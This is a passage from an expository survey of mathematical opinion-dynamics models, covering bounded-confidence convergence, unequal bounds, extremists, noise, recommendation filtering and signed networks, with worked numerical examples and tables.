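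With equal bounds, the process is still guaranteed to stop, but the proof cannot rely on order. One approach uses the energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of agents, with each pair's contribution capped at ε². Each round lowers the energy by at least twice the sum of the agents' squared moves. For the five agents at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, with ε = 0.25, it falls from 0.558 to 0.435 and then to 0.375, where it stays. Since the energy cannot become negative, agents cannot keep making sizeable moves.

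In 2015, Anders Martinsson combined this with an estimate of how quickly opinions even out across a network to prove that the process stops within about n⁴ rounds, however many issues there are. A long chain of agents loses energy more slowly than a compact group, but it also has more energy to lose, and the two effects roughly cancel. Earlier limits had been as high as n¹⁰ times the square of the number of issues. According to the 2025 overview, n⁴ is the best limit known.

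The slowest known examples again take about n² rounds, but with two issues they are easy to construct. In one example, n agents start in a ring, each at distance ε from its two neighbours. The average of an agent's opinion and its neighbours' opinions lies slightly inside the ring, so the ring shrinks by a fraction of about 13/n² per round. With 100 agents, more than 500 rounds pass before any agent hears anyone besides its two neighbours.

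Opinions can also lie on a circle, as compass directions do. Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin proved in 2016 that these opinions still converge, though not always in finite time. The network changes at most on the order of n⁴ times, but these changes can take arbitrarily long to occur.

### Unequal bounds

If agents have different confidence bounds, one can influence another without being influenced in return. Agents can then overtake each other, the energy can rise, and the process may never stop. For example, suppose agents at 0 and 1 have tiny bounds and a third agent, with a bound of 1, starts at 0.2. The first two stay where they are. The third moves to 0.4, 0.467, 0.489 and so on, approaching 0.5 without reaching it.

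Wei Su and colleagues proved in 2017 that if every bound is positive, the highest and lowest opinions stop changing after finitely many rounds. Only the opinions in between can then keep changing. Lorenz, and later Anahita Mirtabatabaei and Francesco Bullo in 2012, conjectured that these opinions also always approach a limit, and simulations seemed to support this.

Two papers in October 2026 overturned this picture. *Non-freezing of the proximity digraph and non-pseudostable convergence...* (Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin, 2026) disproved a supporting conjecture, that the network must eventually stop changing. In its counterexample, which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 found, seven agents converge, but the middle agent is influenced by its two neighbours only in every other round, forever. This happens because the neighbours' final positions lie exactly at the edge of the middle agent's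 range, and the neighbours keep moving from one side of those positions to the other.

*Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, 2026) then disproved the main conjecture with six agents whose opinions repeat every ten rounds forever. Two anchors, at 0 and 1, have bounds of 0.001 and never move. The other four form two pairs that mirror each other around 0.5. Each pair has an outer agent with a bound of 0.25 and an inner agent with a bound of 0.59.

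| Round | Outer agent | Inner agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.251 |
| 7 | 0.112 | 0.271 |
| 8 | 0.128 | 0.278 |
| 9 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.400 |

At first the outer agent hears only the anchor at 0, so it halves its opinion in every round. The inner agent stays at 0.4 because it hears everybody except the anchor at 1. By round 4, the outer agent's mirror image has moved so close to 1 that the inner agent no longer hears it, and the inner agent drops to 0.252. The outer agent can now hear the inner agent, so its opinion rises. Its mirror image moves down at the same time, until the inner agent hears it again and returns to 0.4.

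The cycle does not require an exact starting position. The group approaches the same cycle if the outer agent starts anywhere between 0.139 and 0.140 and its mirror image starts at the matching position. Etesami and Touri also prove that no group with opinions on a line can alternate between only two states.

With three or more issues, opinions can even cycle forever. In *Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause Dynamics*, Proskurnikov and Zabarianska (2026) measure the distance between two agents by adding up their differences on each issue. Four agents with small bounds stay at (0, 0, 0), (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9), and a fifth has a bound of 10.5. From (1, 1, 1), the fifth agent hears all the others and moves to (2, 2, 2). There, it hears only the agent at the origin, because the other three are 11 away, so it moves back to (1, 1, 1).

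Similar arrangements of five agents produce cycles of any length of two or more rounds. This mechanism does not work with ordinary straight-line distance. Proskurnikov and Zabarianska also prove that groups of four or fewer never cycle, whatever the distance measure or number of issues, and that groups of three or fewer always converge.

Convergence can also fail if an agent's bound determines whom it influences rather than whom it hears. Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin (2026), in *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics*, give an example of 53 agents in five clusters whose opinions approach a cycle of 55 rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 found this example too, after many failed attempts, once the researchers had it look for clusters of different sizes.

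Random pairwise meetings prevent such cycles. In *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) prove that under the pairwise rule opinions converge with probability one, whatever the agents' bounds and however many issues there are. From any state, some sequence of meetings gathers the agents into tight clusters that no longer influence each other. Random meetings always have some chance of following such a sequence, and they continue indefinitely, so they eventually follow one. *Multidimensional Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Bounded Confidences and Random Interactions* (2024) gives a related result that random interactions make the process settle in finite time.

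Convergence can still be arbitrarily slow. Suppose two agents are converging on a point, and one of them starts too far from a third agent to be influenced by it. If the point lies just inside that agent's confidence bound around the third agent, it may take any number of meetings to come within range and start moving away from the point.

Nobody knows how common endless cycles are under the Hegselmann-Krause rule. Since small changes to the starting opinions do not destroy them, Hegarty and colleagues expect random starts to produce them with a probability above zero, but nobody has estimated that probability. It is also unknown whether a group can keep moving forever without settling into a cycle, and whether five agents with opinions on a line are enough to produce a cycle.

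## Unequal bounds, extremists, noise and changing networks

In the plain bounded-confidence model, all agents have the same confidence bound, respond only to each other, and average opinions without error. Changing any of these assumptions can change the outcome, often in an unexpected direction. Even in the plain model, widening the bound can unexpectedly turn consensus into disagreement.

### When a wider bound destroys consensus

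The outcome changes irregularly as ε grows, and consensus at one value of ε can break down at a larger one. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, writes that the original 2002 analysis of the model, which had suggested smooth changes, completely overlooked this.

Seven agents are enough to show the effect under the Hegselmann-Krause rule. Four start at 0 and the others at 0.05, 0.45 and 0.85.

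| Round | ε = 0.40 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (four agents), 0.05, 0.45, 0.85 | 0 (four agents), 0.05, 0.45, 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.01 (four), 0.08, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.08 (five), 0.19, 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.02 (four), 0.10, 0.39, 0.55 | 0.10 (six), 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.10 (five), 0.16, 0.47 | no change |
| 4 | all at 0.16 | no change |

The agent at 0.45 is the only link between the highest agent and the rest. With the narrower bound it hears one agent on each side, so it stays where it is while the highest agent moves down towards it. With the wider bound it also hears the four agents at 0, which pull it down to 0.19 in a single round. By then the highest agent has only moved down to 0.65. It stays there because its nearest neighbour is now 0.457 away, just outside the bound.

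Hegselmann gives an algorithm that lists every value of ε at which the process changes, for any given starting opinions. It first runs the process with ε set to the smallest distance between two different opinions. The next value on the list is the smallest distance, in any round of that run, that was too large for two agents to influence each other. For five agents at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, the list begins with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.411. Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, proves that two consecutive values produce identical opinions up to the round in which the distance that sets the larger value occurs.

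Every value on the list exactly equals a distance between two agents' opinions, so a tiny rounding error can decide whether the agents influence each other. Hegselmann therefore uses exact fractions instead of the usual computer arithmetic.

Kurz proved that the list is always finite. Molignini offers another proof, but it has a gap, because an increasing sequence of numbers below 1 can be infinite.

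In large populations with evenly spread opinions, the irregularity appears as the returning consensus described earlier. *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics* (Lorenz, 2006) reports that consensus broke down at ε = 0.19 and returned at 0.174. Between 0.174 and 0.152, the outcome alternated between consensus and three clusters. The effect appeared with 1,001 agents but not with 101.

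Part of this pattern has now been proved. *A rigorous formulation of and partial results on Lorenz's "consensus strikes back" phenomenon* (2021) conjectures that the switching disappears with enough agents. Three clusters would then form for ε between about 0.176 and 0.191, with consensus both above that interval and below it, down to about 0.146. Using large computations, the paper proves consensus for ε above roughly 0.192 and for values close to 1/6. So far, only simulations show consensus breaking down between these ranges.

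### Mixing open-minded and closed-minded agents

If agents have different bounds, one open-minded agent can unite a group. The five agents at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 needed a common bound of 0.4 to agree. The table shows the outcome when one agent has a wider bound and the other four have a bound of 0.25.

| Open-minded agent | Final opinions |
|---|---|
| none | three at 0.20, two at 0.90 |
| the one at 0.8, with a bound of 0.45 | all at 0.49, after 15 rounds |
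| the one at 0.4, with a bound of 0.60 | two at 0.15, one near 0.525, two at 0.90 |

In the second case, the open-minded agent moves down until the three low agents can hear it. Because it can also hear the highest agent, which has stopped at 0.73, it then moves gradually upwards and pulls the low agents with it. After 13 rounds the highest agent can hear it again, and two rounds later all the agents agree.

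In the third case, the open-minded agent hears both camps, but neither can hear it. It approaches a point between them and stays there, leaving the group more divided than it would have been with equal bounds. So where the open-minded agent starts and who can hear it matter as much as how open-minded it is.

Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, showed that agents with two different bounds can reach consensus even when neither bound would be enough alone. Under the pairwise rule, 1,000 agents form four large clusters with a bound of 0.11 and two with a bound of 0.22. When half the agents had each bound, all but a few extreme agents agreed. Lorenz also reports an earlier finding by Weisbuch and colleagues that eight agents with a bound of 0.4 eventually bring 192 agents with a bound of 0.2 to consensus, which is not very surprising because 0.4 is enough for near-consensus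 by itself.

Both groups contribute to this result. The closed-minded agents preserve a small cluster in the centre, which open-minded agents would have left for the large clusters on either side. The open-minded agents on both sides take this central cluster's opinions into account and slowly draw the other closed-minded agents towards it.

The drawback is that the whole population can drift. When an open-minded agent hears a closed-minded one that does not hear it, only the open-minded agent moves, so the mean opinion is no longer fixed even under the pairwise rule. In one of Lorenz's density calculations with the Hegselmann-Krause rule, 80% of the population had a bound of 0.1 and 20% had 0.3. Opinions started almost evenly spread, and their mean rose from 0.475 to 0.748. Small chance differences can decide where such a drift leads. Two runs with 45 closed-minded and five open-minded agents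 had the same starting opinions and differed only in which agents were open-minded. One run ended in consensus at an extreme opinion, while the other left the five open-minded agents stuck between two closed-minded clusters.

*When open mindedness hinders consensus* (2020) simulates large populations whose bounds are spread between a lower and an upper limit. It finds that adding very open-minded agents can destroy consensus as long as closed-minded ones remain. Moderately open-minded agents unite the population better because they move towards the majority more slowly, which gives others time to follow. *Collective effects of the cost of opinion change* (2020) finds the unexpected consensus around a lower limit of 0.05 and an upper limit of 0.3. The midpoint of these limits, 0.175, is below the 0.19 that a population with equal bounds needs to reach consensus.

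### A few very certain extremists

Lorenz did not plant extremists in his runs, but Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002) did in *How can extremism prevail?*, to find out when a small and very certain minority takes over a population.

Opinions in this model run from -1 to 1. Each agent also has an uncertainty u, so that it covers a segment from x - u to x + u. When agent i influences agent j, the effect depends on h, the length of the overlap between their segments. If h is greater than u_i, agent j changes both its opinion and its uncertainty:

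x_j → x_j + μ(h/u_i - 1)(x_i - x_j)

u_j → u_j + μ(h/u_i - 1)(u_i - u_j)

An agent influences another only if the overlap between their opinion ranges is larger than the influencing agent's uncertainty. Because the formula divides by that uncertainty, more confident agents are more persuasive. Suppose a moderate at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.4 meets an extremist at 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and μ is 0.5. The moderate moves to 0.45, and its uncertainty falls to 0.75. If the agent at 0.9 had been as uncertain as the moderate, the moderate would have moved only to 0.16. The extremist does not move, because the overlap of 0.2 is smaller than the moderate's uncertainty.

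Four runs with 200 agents show the possible outcomes. All four used μ = 0.5, an uncertainty of 0.1 for the extremists, and the same number of extremists at each end.

| Uncertainty of moderates | Share of extremists | Where the moderates ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | in the centre, except for 4% |
| 1.2 | 25% | 43% at the positive extreme, 56% at the negative |
| 1.4 | 10% | 98% at the negative extreme |
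| 1.4 | 10% | in the centre, except for one agent |

When moderates are fairly certain, extremists attract only those who start close to them. When moderates are very uncertain, extremists at both ends can influence most of the population, and chance can decide the outcome, as it did in the last two runs. In both, the moderates first gathered near the centre while their uncertainty fell. If the central cluster is slightly off-centre, it loses contact with the further extreme first. Now and then one of its members meets an extremist from the nearer side and jumps outwards. The majority pulls that agent back but moves a little towards it, and after many such episodes the whole cluster reaches the extreme. If the cluster loses contact with both extremes, it stays in the centre.

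Deffuant and colleagues checked whether these outcomes depend on the details of the rule. With a sharp cut-off and fixed uncertainties, one-sided takeovers still occurred when the moderates' uncertainty was around 1, but two-sided splits became rare. Above 1.2, the moderates always stayed in the centre because they still heard both extremes and the two pulls balanced. Independent re-implementations of the original model have reproduced all three outcomes, but not the published map of which settings produce each outcome. One-sided takeovers were less common in the re-implementations and needed more extremists.

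### Radical groups

Hegselmann (2014) reports in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* that in some settings a larger radical group or a more charismatic leader leads to less radicalisation.

A small example under the Hegselmann-Krause rule shows why. Some radicals hold the opinion 1 and never move. Three ordinary agents start at 0.6, 0.78 and 0.9, and they treat the radicals like any other agent.

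| Radicals | ε | Where the ordinary agents end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | all three at 1 |
| 6 | 0.22 | two at 1, one at 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.21 | all three at 1 |

With six radicals and ε = 0.22, the middle agent, at 0.78, hears all of them at once and jumps to 0.92. The lowest agent, at 0.6, has moved only to 0.69, so it loses its one contact with the others and never becomes radical. Three radicals pull the middle agent only to 0.88, which is still within the lowest agent's bound. A slightly narrower bound has the same effect as fewer radicals, because the middle agent cannot hear the radicals until the lowest agent has come closer. A single leader whose opinion counted six times would have exactly the same effect as the six radicals.

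### A pull towards the truth

Agents in these models know nothing about the world except each other's opinions. Hegselmann and Krause later added a signal from outside, as Hegselmann (2022), in *Two-armed bandits versus Carnapian truth seekers and epistemic free riders*, recounts. With T for the true value, the rule is

x_i(t+1) = αT + (1-α) × (mean of all opinions within ε of x_i(t))

The weight α is positive for truth-seekers and zero for agents who only follow their peers. The formula resembles the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, but all truth-seekers share the same anchor, so it brings agents together, whereas individual anchors would keep them apart.

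A few truth-seekers can lead everybody to the truth if their opinions stay close enough to those of the others. Suppose a whole group agrees on an opinion m below T, and some members then begin to seek the truth. After one round they are ahead of the others by α(T - m). If this lead is no more than ε, the others still take their opinions into account and move towards them. The lead shrinks as the group approaches T, so it stays within ε. If a fraction f of the group seeks the truth, the group's mean covers a share αf of the remaining distance to T in every round. A smaller fraction slows the group's convergence to T but does not prevent it.

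In one example, ten agents start at 0.3, the truth is 0.9, and ε is 0.2. If one of them is a truth-seeker with α = 0.3, it moves the group's mean 3% of the remaining way per round, so the mean covers nine tenths of the distance in about 76 rounds. With α = 0.5, the truth-seeker moves to 0.6 in the first round, beyond the others' range. It reaches the truth alone, and the other nine stay at 0.3 permanently.

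Scattered opinions make it harder for everyone to reach the truth T, because a cluster without a truth-seeker stays where it is unless another group passes within ε of it on the way to T. A few truth-seekers therefore help most if they start in different parts of the opinion range. If they all started close to T, they would never reach the distant clusters.

### Noise

Clusters more than ε apart are permanent only if agents make no errors. Suppose that under the Hegselmann-Krause rule each agent adopts the mean of the opinions within ε of its own and then adds a random error of at most δ. The errors within a cluster do not cancel completely, so its mean wanders. Two clusters will eventually come within ε of each other, and averaging then pulls them together.

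This can take a long time. Take two clusters of 50 agents each, 0.3 apart, with ε = 0.2 and errors spread evenly between -0.01 and 0.01. The distance between their means typically changes by about 0.001 per round, and it has to shrink by nearly 0.1 before agents in one cluster come within ε of agents in the other. This usually takes thousands of rounds because the distance is as likely to grow as to shrink in each round.

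Once the clusters merge, errors of this size cannot separate them, because any two members of a cluster are at most 2δ apart and always influence each other as long as δ is no more than half of ε. Small noise therefore eventually produces near-consensus for any confidence bound, while larger errors can break clusters up again.

Noise can also come from agents who occasionally replace their opinion with a random one. These agents act like the extra agent in the stability test of Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis, so equal clusters less than 2ε apart tend to merge. Clusters further apart can last a long time even though their members keep changing.

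### Fixed networks, cut ties and recommendations

Bounded confidence divides a population because agents lose contact as their opinions move, not because they start out with like-minded contacts. Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, linked all agents who started within 0.15 of each other and kept those links fixed. The agents reached consensus, whereas the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.15 had produced two camps.

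Networks can also limit the influence of extremists. In *The role of network topology on extremism propagation*, Amblard and Deffuant placed the model with extremists on small-world networks, in which most ties are local and a few lead to random distant agents. Lorenz reports that the drift to a single extreme appeared only when enough of the ties were random. With mostly local ties, the moderates presumably cannot form the single central cluster that this drift requires.

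On social media, people can also cut ties with those they disagree with. In a 2020 model by Sasahara and colleagues, agents average the posts they see from accounts within their confidence bound, and sometimes unfollow one account and follow another. Smaller confidence bounds produced more echo chambers, and changing ties made them appear sooner. A tie to somebody with a distant opinion has no effect at first, but could have one later if their opinions move closer. Cutting the tie removes that possibility and frees a place for somebody more similar.

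In *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*, Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe (2026) extend this model to agents who also exchange the beliefs behind their opinions, for instance that a tram line would reduce traffic. They count a group as an echo chamber only if its members agree, listen mainly to each other, and do not grow further apart over time. Keeping each agent's opinions and beliefs consistent produced more but smaller echo chambers of shared belief. An earlier version of the paper also reported more echo chambers of shared opinion, but they withdrew that finding after correcting an error in their code.

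A recommendation system can divide a population without removing any ties, by influencing who meets whom. Sîrbu and colleagues modelled this in 2019 by replacing the random choice of partner in the pairwise rule with a choice weighted by d^(-γ), where d is the distance between the two agents' opinions and γ is the strength of the filter. They found that filtering produced more clusters, even at values of ε that would otherwise lead to consensus, and opinions took much longer to settle.

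In the five-agent example, suppose ε is 0.45, μ is 0.5 and the agent at 0.4 is the first to pick a partner. If it meets the agent at 0 or 0.2, it moves down and leaves a gap of at least 0.5 below the agent at 0.8, which splits the group permanently. A filter with γ = 2 raises the chance of this from 50% to 78%. It also lowers the chance of meeting the agent at 0.8, which would bring the two sides closer, from 25% to 16%.

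According to Lorenz, someone who controls which agents meet, and when, can either enforce or prevent consensus over a wide range of confidence bounds.

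## Repulsion from opponents and hostile ties

Repulsion can push two camps further apart, whereas bounded confidence can at most keep them apart. An agent that gives a peer negative weight moves away from that peer's opinion and can end up outside the range of opinions its group started with.

*Opinion Dynamics* distinguishes these models by what triggers repulsion. In some models the trigger is the distance between two agents' opinions, so the same two agents can repel each other at one time and attract each other at another. In others it is a hostile tie that doesn't change with the agents' opinions, so enemies repel each other even if they nearly agree, while friends attract each other however far apart their opinions are.

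### Attraction, indifference and rejection

The best-known distance rule comes from *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior* (Jager and Amblard, 2004). It follows Social Judgment Theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland published in 1961. The theory holds that people move towards positions close to their own, move away from very distant ones, and don't move in response to those in between.

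Jager and Amblard's model adds a second threshold to the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule. Agents attract each other as before if their opinions differ by less than the confidence bound, now called the acceptance threshold. If they differ by more than the second threshold, the rejection threshold, each moves away from the other by a fraction μ of the distance between them. If the difference falls between the two thresholds, in the zone of indifference, neither moves. For example, with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 and μ = 0.1, agents at 0.2 and 0.8 move to 0.14 and 0.86, while agents at 0.4 and 0.8 stay where they are. Jager and Amblard use a narrow zone of indifference to represent people who care strongly about an issue.

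Their simulations had 400 agents, with μ = 0.1 and opinions spread evenly from -1 to 1. The middle columns of the table follow from that even spread.

| Acceptance and rejection thresholds | Pairs that attract at the start | Pairs that repel at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 36% | 49% | two camps, one at each end |
| 1.2 and 1.6 | 84% | 4% | consensus near the average |
| 0.6 and 1.2 | 51% | 16% | three groups, at the ends and in the centre |
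| 0.2 and 1.6 | 19% | 4% | five groups, at the ends, in the centre and at ±0.4 |

The number of groups depends on how much of the scale is too close to both extremes for either to repel agents there. With a rejection threshold of 1.6, a group at -1 repels only agents above 0.6, and a group at 1 repels only those below -0.6. Neither group repels agents between -0.6 and 0.6, so these agents behave as they would under plain bounded confidence. This zone is 1.2 wide, which leaves room for about three clusters if the acceptance threshold is 0.2, by the rough estimate of one cluster for every two acceptance thresholds. With a rejection threshold of 1.2, the zone is only 0.4 wide and has room for one cluster. With a rejection threshold below 1, there is no such zone.

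The same three kinds of outcome appeared when agents on a grid could meet only their four neighbours. Population size mattered more, since settings that produced consensus among 2,500 agents on the grid left 10,000 agents with opinions that varied gradually from one region to the next.

### When the centre gives way

Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, drop the zone of indifference and assume instead that people who disagree interact less often. At each step, a random agent picks another, at a distance d, and interacts with it with probability

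(1/2)^(d/E)

where E is the exposure, the distance at which the probability is one half. If the other's opinion lies within the agent's tolerance, the agent moves a fraction R of the distance towards it. Otherwise it moves the same fraction away, though never beyond 0 or 1. Only the agent that did the picking moves. In the standard setting there are 100 agents, whose opinions start on a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The exposure is 0.1, and both the tolerance and R are 0.25.

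The outcome depends largely on tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.25 or below, the population splits into camps at 0 and 1, much further apart than they began. At 0.55 or above, it reaches consensus. The fraction R mostly affects how quickly the population reaches either outcome.

Between these values, the population can first gather in the centre and then move to the extremes. With a tolerance of 0.25, about 80 moderates soon formed a majority, with some ten extremists on either side. The majority then slowly shrank, and after 2.5 million steps every agent was at one of the extremes. If each agent is active once a day, that many steps take about 70 years. With a tolerance of 0.35, the majority was larger, about 90 agents, and stayed between 0.45 and 0.55 for the whole run.

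This small difference in tolerance can determine whether a moderate returns to the centre after meeting extremists. A moderate at 0.5 who interacts with an extremist at 0 moves to 0.625, and after a second interaction to 0.78, which is 0.28 from the other moderates. With a tolerance of 0.25, the moderates repel it and the extremists at 1 attract it. With a tolerance of 0.35, the moderates still attract it, and it usually returns because they far outnumber the extremists. A few extremists can also help keep moderates near the centre, because those on each side push stray moderates back towards the middle.

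More contact between people who disagree can make matters worse. With a tolerance of 0.3, the moderate majority survived at an exposure of 0.1 or less, but the population polarised quickly at 0.15 or more. The average effect of picking a partner, which is the size of the move times the chance that it happens, explains this:

| Exposure | Average move towards a partner 0.1 away | Average move away from a partner 0.5 away |
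|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.022 |

Doubling exposure raises attraction by less than half but makes repulsion more than five times as strong. This result depends on Axelrod and colleagues' assumption that tolerance and exposure are independent, which means agents never become more tolerant through contact. The model therefore applies to people whose intolerance is fixed, and cannot show whether contact would change it.

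Polarisation fell sharply when agents had a weak attachment to their first opinions. In this version, the chosen agent sometimes moves towards its own initial opinion instead of interacting. When this happened in 1% of steps, the final variance was roughly half as large, and the two camps stayed around 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.9. From 4% upwards, the variance remained close to its low initial level. Axelrod and colleagues interpret the attachment as economic self-interest, but it works much like stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Even a rate of 1% matters because agents at 0 and 1 interact with a probability of only about one in a thousand when they pick each other. An extremist therefore returns towards its first opinion far more often than the other side pushes it away.

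A crisis that moves everyone's opinion in the same direction counters polarisation only if it is very large or comes early. Axelrod and colleagues shifted all opinions to the right after 500,000 steps, when small groups of extremists had already formed. Shifts of up to 0.15 made no lasting difference. Shifts between 0.2 and 0.7 merged the moderates with the right-hand extremists, and the population ended with about 20 agents at one end and 80 at the other. Consensus required a shift of at least 0.75, enough to bring agents who were at 0 within the tolerance of those at 1.

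All of this presupposes that people do move away from opinions they dislike, for which Axelrod and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

### Why long-range ties can divide

In averaging models, a tie between two distant communities brings their opinions together. Flache and Macy (2011) found in *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization* that this effect reverses if influence can be negative.

Flache and Macy's agents hold opinions from -1 to 1 on two issues. The weight one agent gives another is 1 minus their average distance on the issues, so it turns negative when that distance exceeds 1. In a comparison version, the weight is 1 minus half that distance, so it is never negative. The 100 agents live in 20 "caves" of five, and each agent has ties to everyone else in its cave. Flache and Macy measure polarisation by the variance of the distances between pairs of agents. This is 0 in a consensus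 and close to 1 when two equal camps disagree completely on both issues.

| Network | Only positive influence | Negative influence possible |
|---|---|---|
| separate caves | about 0.03 | about 0.23 |
| separate caves plus about 29 random ties | about 0.01 | about 0.5 |
| caves joined in a ring | close to 0 | about 0.4 |
| ring plus 20 ties between neighbouring caves | close to 0 | about 0.4 |
| ring plus 20 random ties | close to 0 | about 0.55 |

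In the last two rows, twenty extra random ties, most of them between distant caves, raised polarisation sharply. Twenty extra ties between neighbouring caves left it unchanged, so the number of ties does not explain the rise.

Without ties between caves, most caves settle on a moderate opinion. In a few, some members start so far apart that they repel each other, and the cave splits between two extremes. A long-range tie can connect a moderate in one cave to an extremist in another. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one issue and the extremist is at 1. A moderate at exactly 0 gives the extremist no weight. A moderate at 0.1 gives it a weight of 0.1 and moves towards it, while one at -0.1 gives it a weight of -0.1 and moves away. In both of these cases, the moderate leaves the centre and begins to influence its own cave. The extremist barely responds to the moderate, because opponents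 in its own cave keep pushing it towards 1.

This happens only if ties within a neighbourhood are friendlier than ties across the network. In the standard setting they are, because weights are positive on average at the start and neighbours have time to become alike. When Flache and Macy made negative weights as likely as positive ones at the start, long-range ties no longer polarised the population more than short ones. Polarisation also practically vanished with ten issues, because the average disagreement between two agents across ten unrelated opinions is rarely large. The article misprints the formula that slows opinions down near the ends of the scale, although the simulations used the right one. Anyone rebuilding the model will need the correction that Flache and Macy published later.

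### Friends, enemies and structural balance

Under distance rules, agents are opponents if their opinions are far enough apart, whereas in a signed network they are opponents if the tie between them is hostile. *The Evolution of Beliefs over Signed Social Networks* traces the idea of signed ties to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who distinguished friendly from hostile ties in the 1940s. Most models keep these ties fixed while opinions change, although *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) also describes some in which ties and opinions change together.

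A signed network is structurally balanced if its agents can be split into two camps, with only friendly ties inside each camp and only hostile ties between them. Frank Harary proved in 1953 that a network is balanced exactly when no closed loop of ties contains an odd number of hostile ones. If every agent has a tie to every other, checking each group of three is enough. Three mutual friends are balanced, as are two friends with a common enemy, but two enemies with a common friend and three mutual enemies are not. A weaker form of balance allows more than two camps, so three mutual enemies satisfy it.

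*Spreading and Structural Balance on Signed Networks* (2022) describes two basic rules for how enemies influence each other. Under the opposing rule, an agent moves towards the negative of its enemy's opinion. Under the repelling rule, it moves away from its enemy's opinion. The choice of rule can determine whether opinions on the same network settle or diverge.

### The opposing rule

The opposing rule comes from Altafini, in *Consensus problems on networks with antagonistic interactions* (2013), who formulated it in continuous time. Shi, Altafini and Baras (2017), in *Dynamics over Signed Networks*, give a version for separate rounds. Along a hostile tie of strength β, agent i responds to agent j as follows:

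x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + β(-x_j(t) - x_i(t))

Friends attract each other as in the French-DeGroot model. The rule needs a scale with a neutral point at 0, such as -1 to 1. On that scale the five agents from earlier start at -1, -0.6, -0.2, 0.6 and 1. Suppose the first three form one camp and the other two form the other. With equal weights, each agent in the lower camp averages its own camp's opinions with the negatives of the other camp's:

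(-1 - 0.6 - 0.2 - 0.6 - 1)/5 = -0.68

The agents in the upper camp all arrive at 0.68. After one step, the group has settled into what Altafini calls bipartite consensus, in which all agents hold equally strong opinions but the two camps are on opposite sides.

In any connected, balanced network, the two camps settle on opposite opinions if ties are mutual and not too strong. The proof starts by reversing the sign of every opinion in one camp. An agent that moved towards the negative of an enemy's opinion now moves towards the opinion itself, so all ties are friendly and ordinary averaging leads to consensus. Restoring the original signs then gives the two camps opposite opinions. In a group of n, each camp's final opinion is the sum of its own initial opinions minus the sum of the other camp's, all divided by n.

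Hostility need not widen the gap between the camps. In the example the gap falls slightly, from 1.4 to 1.36, and for camps of equal size it always ends where it started. But the rule can separate camps that start in agreement. If three allies and their common enemy all start at 0.5, the allies end at 0.25 and the enemy at -0.25. No agent can become more extreme than the most extreme agent was at the start, because every new opinion is an average of old opinions and their negatives.

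If the network is not balanced, all opinions go to 0. One friendship across the divide is enough. Suppose that the agents at -0.2 and 0.6 in the example become friends and all other ties stay the same:

| Round | Opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | -1, -0.60, -0.20, 0.60, 1 |
| 1 | -0.68, -0.68, -0.44, 0.60, 0.68 |
| 2 | -0.62, -0.62, -0.38, 0.44, 0.62 |

After ten rounds, every opinion is within about 0.21 of neutral. Agents can now match all their friends and oppose all their enemies only if they all hold the opinion 0. Even the smallest inconsistency among the ties therefore gradually moves every opinion to 0, however hostile the rest of the network is.

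Shi, Proutiere and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Beliefs over Signed Social Networks*, find this collapse hard to reconcile with real societies. They also note that the rule gives the neutral point a special meaning. The rule makes sense if people deliberately take the opposite side from their enemies, or deceive them by stating the reverse of what they think. It makes less sense for a question such as the right speed on a highway, where an opinion has no natural opposite.

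### The repelling rule

Shi, Proutiere and colleagues studied the alternative, in which an agent keeps its distance from an enemy wherever the two are on the scale:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) - β(x_j(t) - x_i(t))

The peer weight between enemies is -β. If β is 0.2, two enemies with opinions of 0.4 and 0.6 each move 0.04 outwards in the first step, to 0.36 and 0.64. The gap between them grows by a factor of 1.4 at each step, from 0.20 to 0.28 after the first and 0.77 after the fourth. A fifth step would take both opinions outside a scale from 0 to 1.

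Shared friends can keep two enemies' opinions from moving apart. The next table adds friends at 0.5, each linked to both enemies by a mutual peer weight of 0.2.

| Common friends | Factor by which the gap changes each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | the gap grows without limit |
| 1 | 1.2 | the gap grows without limit |
| 2 | 1.0 | the gap stays at 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.8 | consensus |

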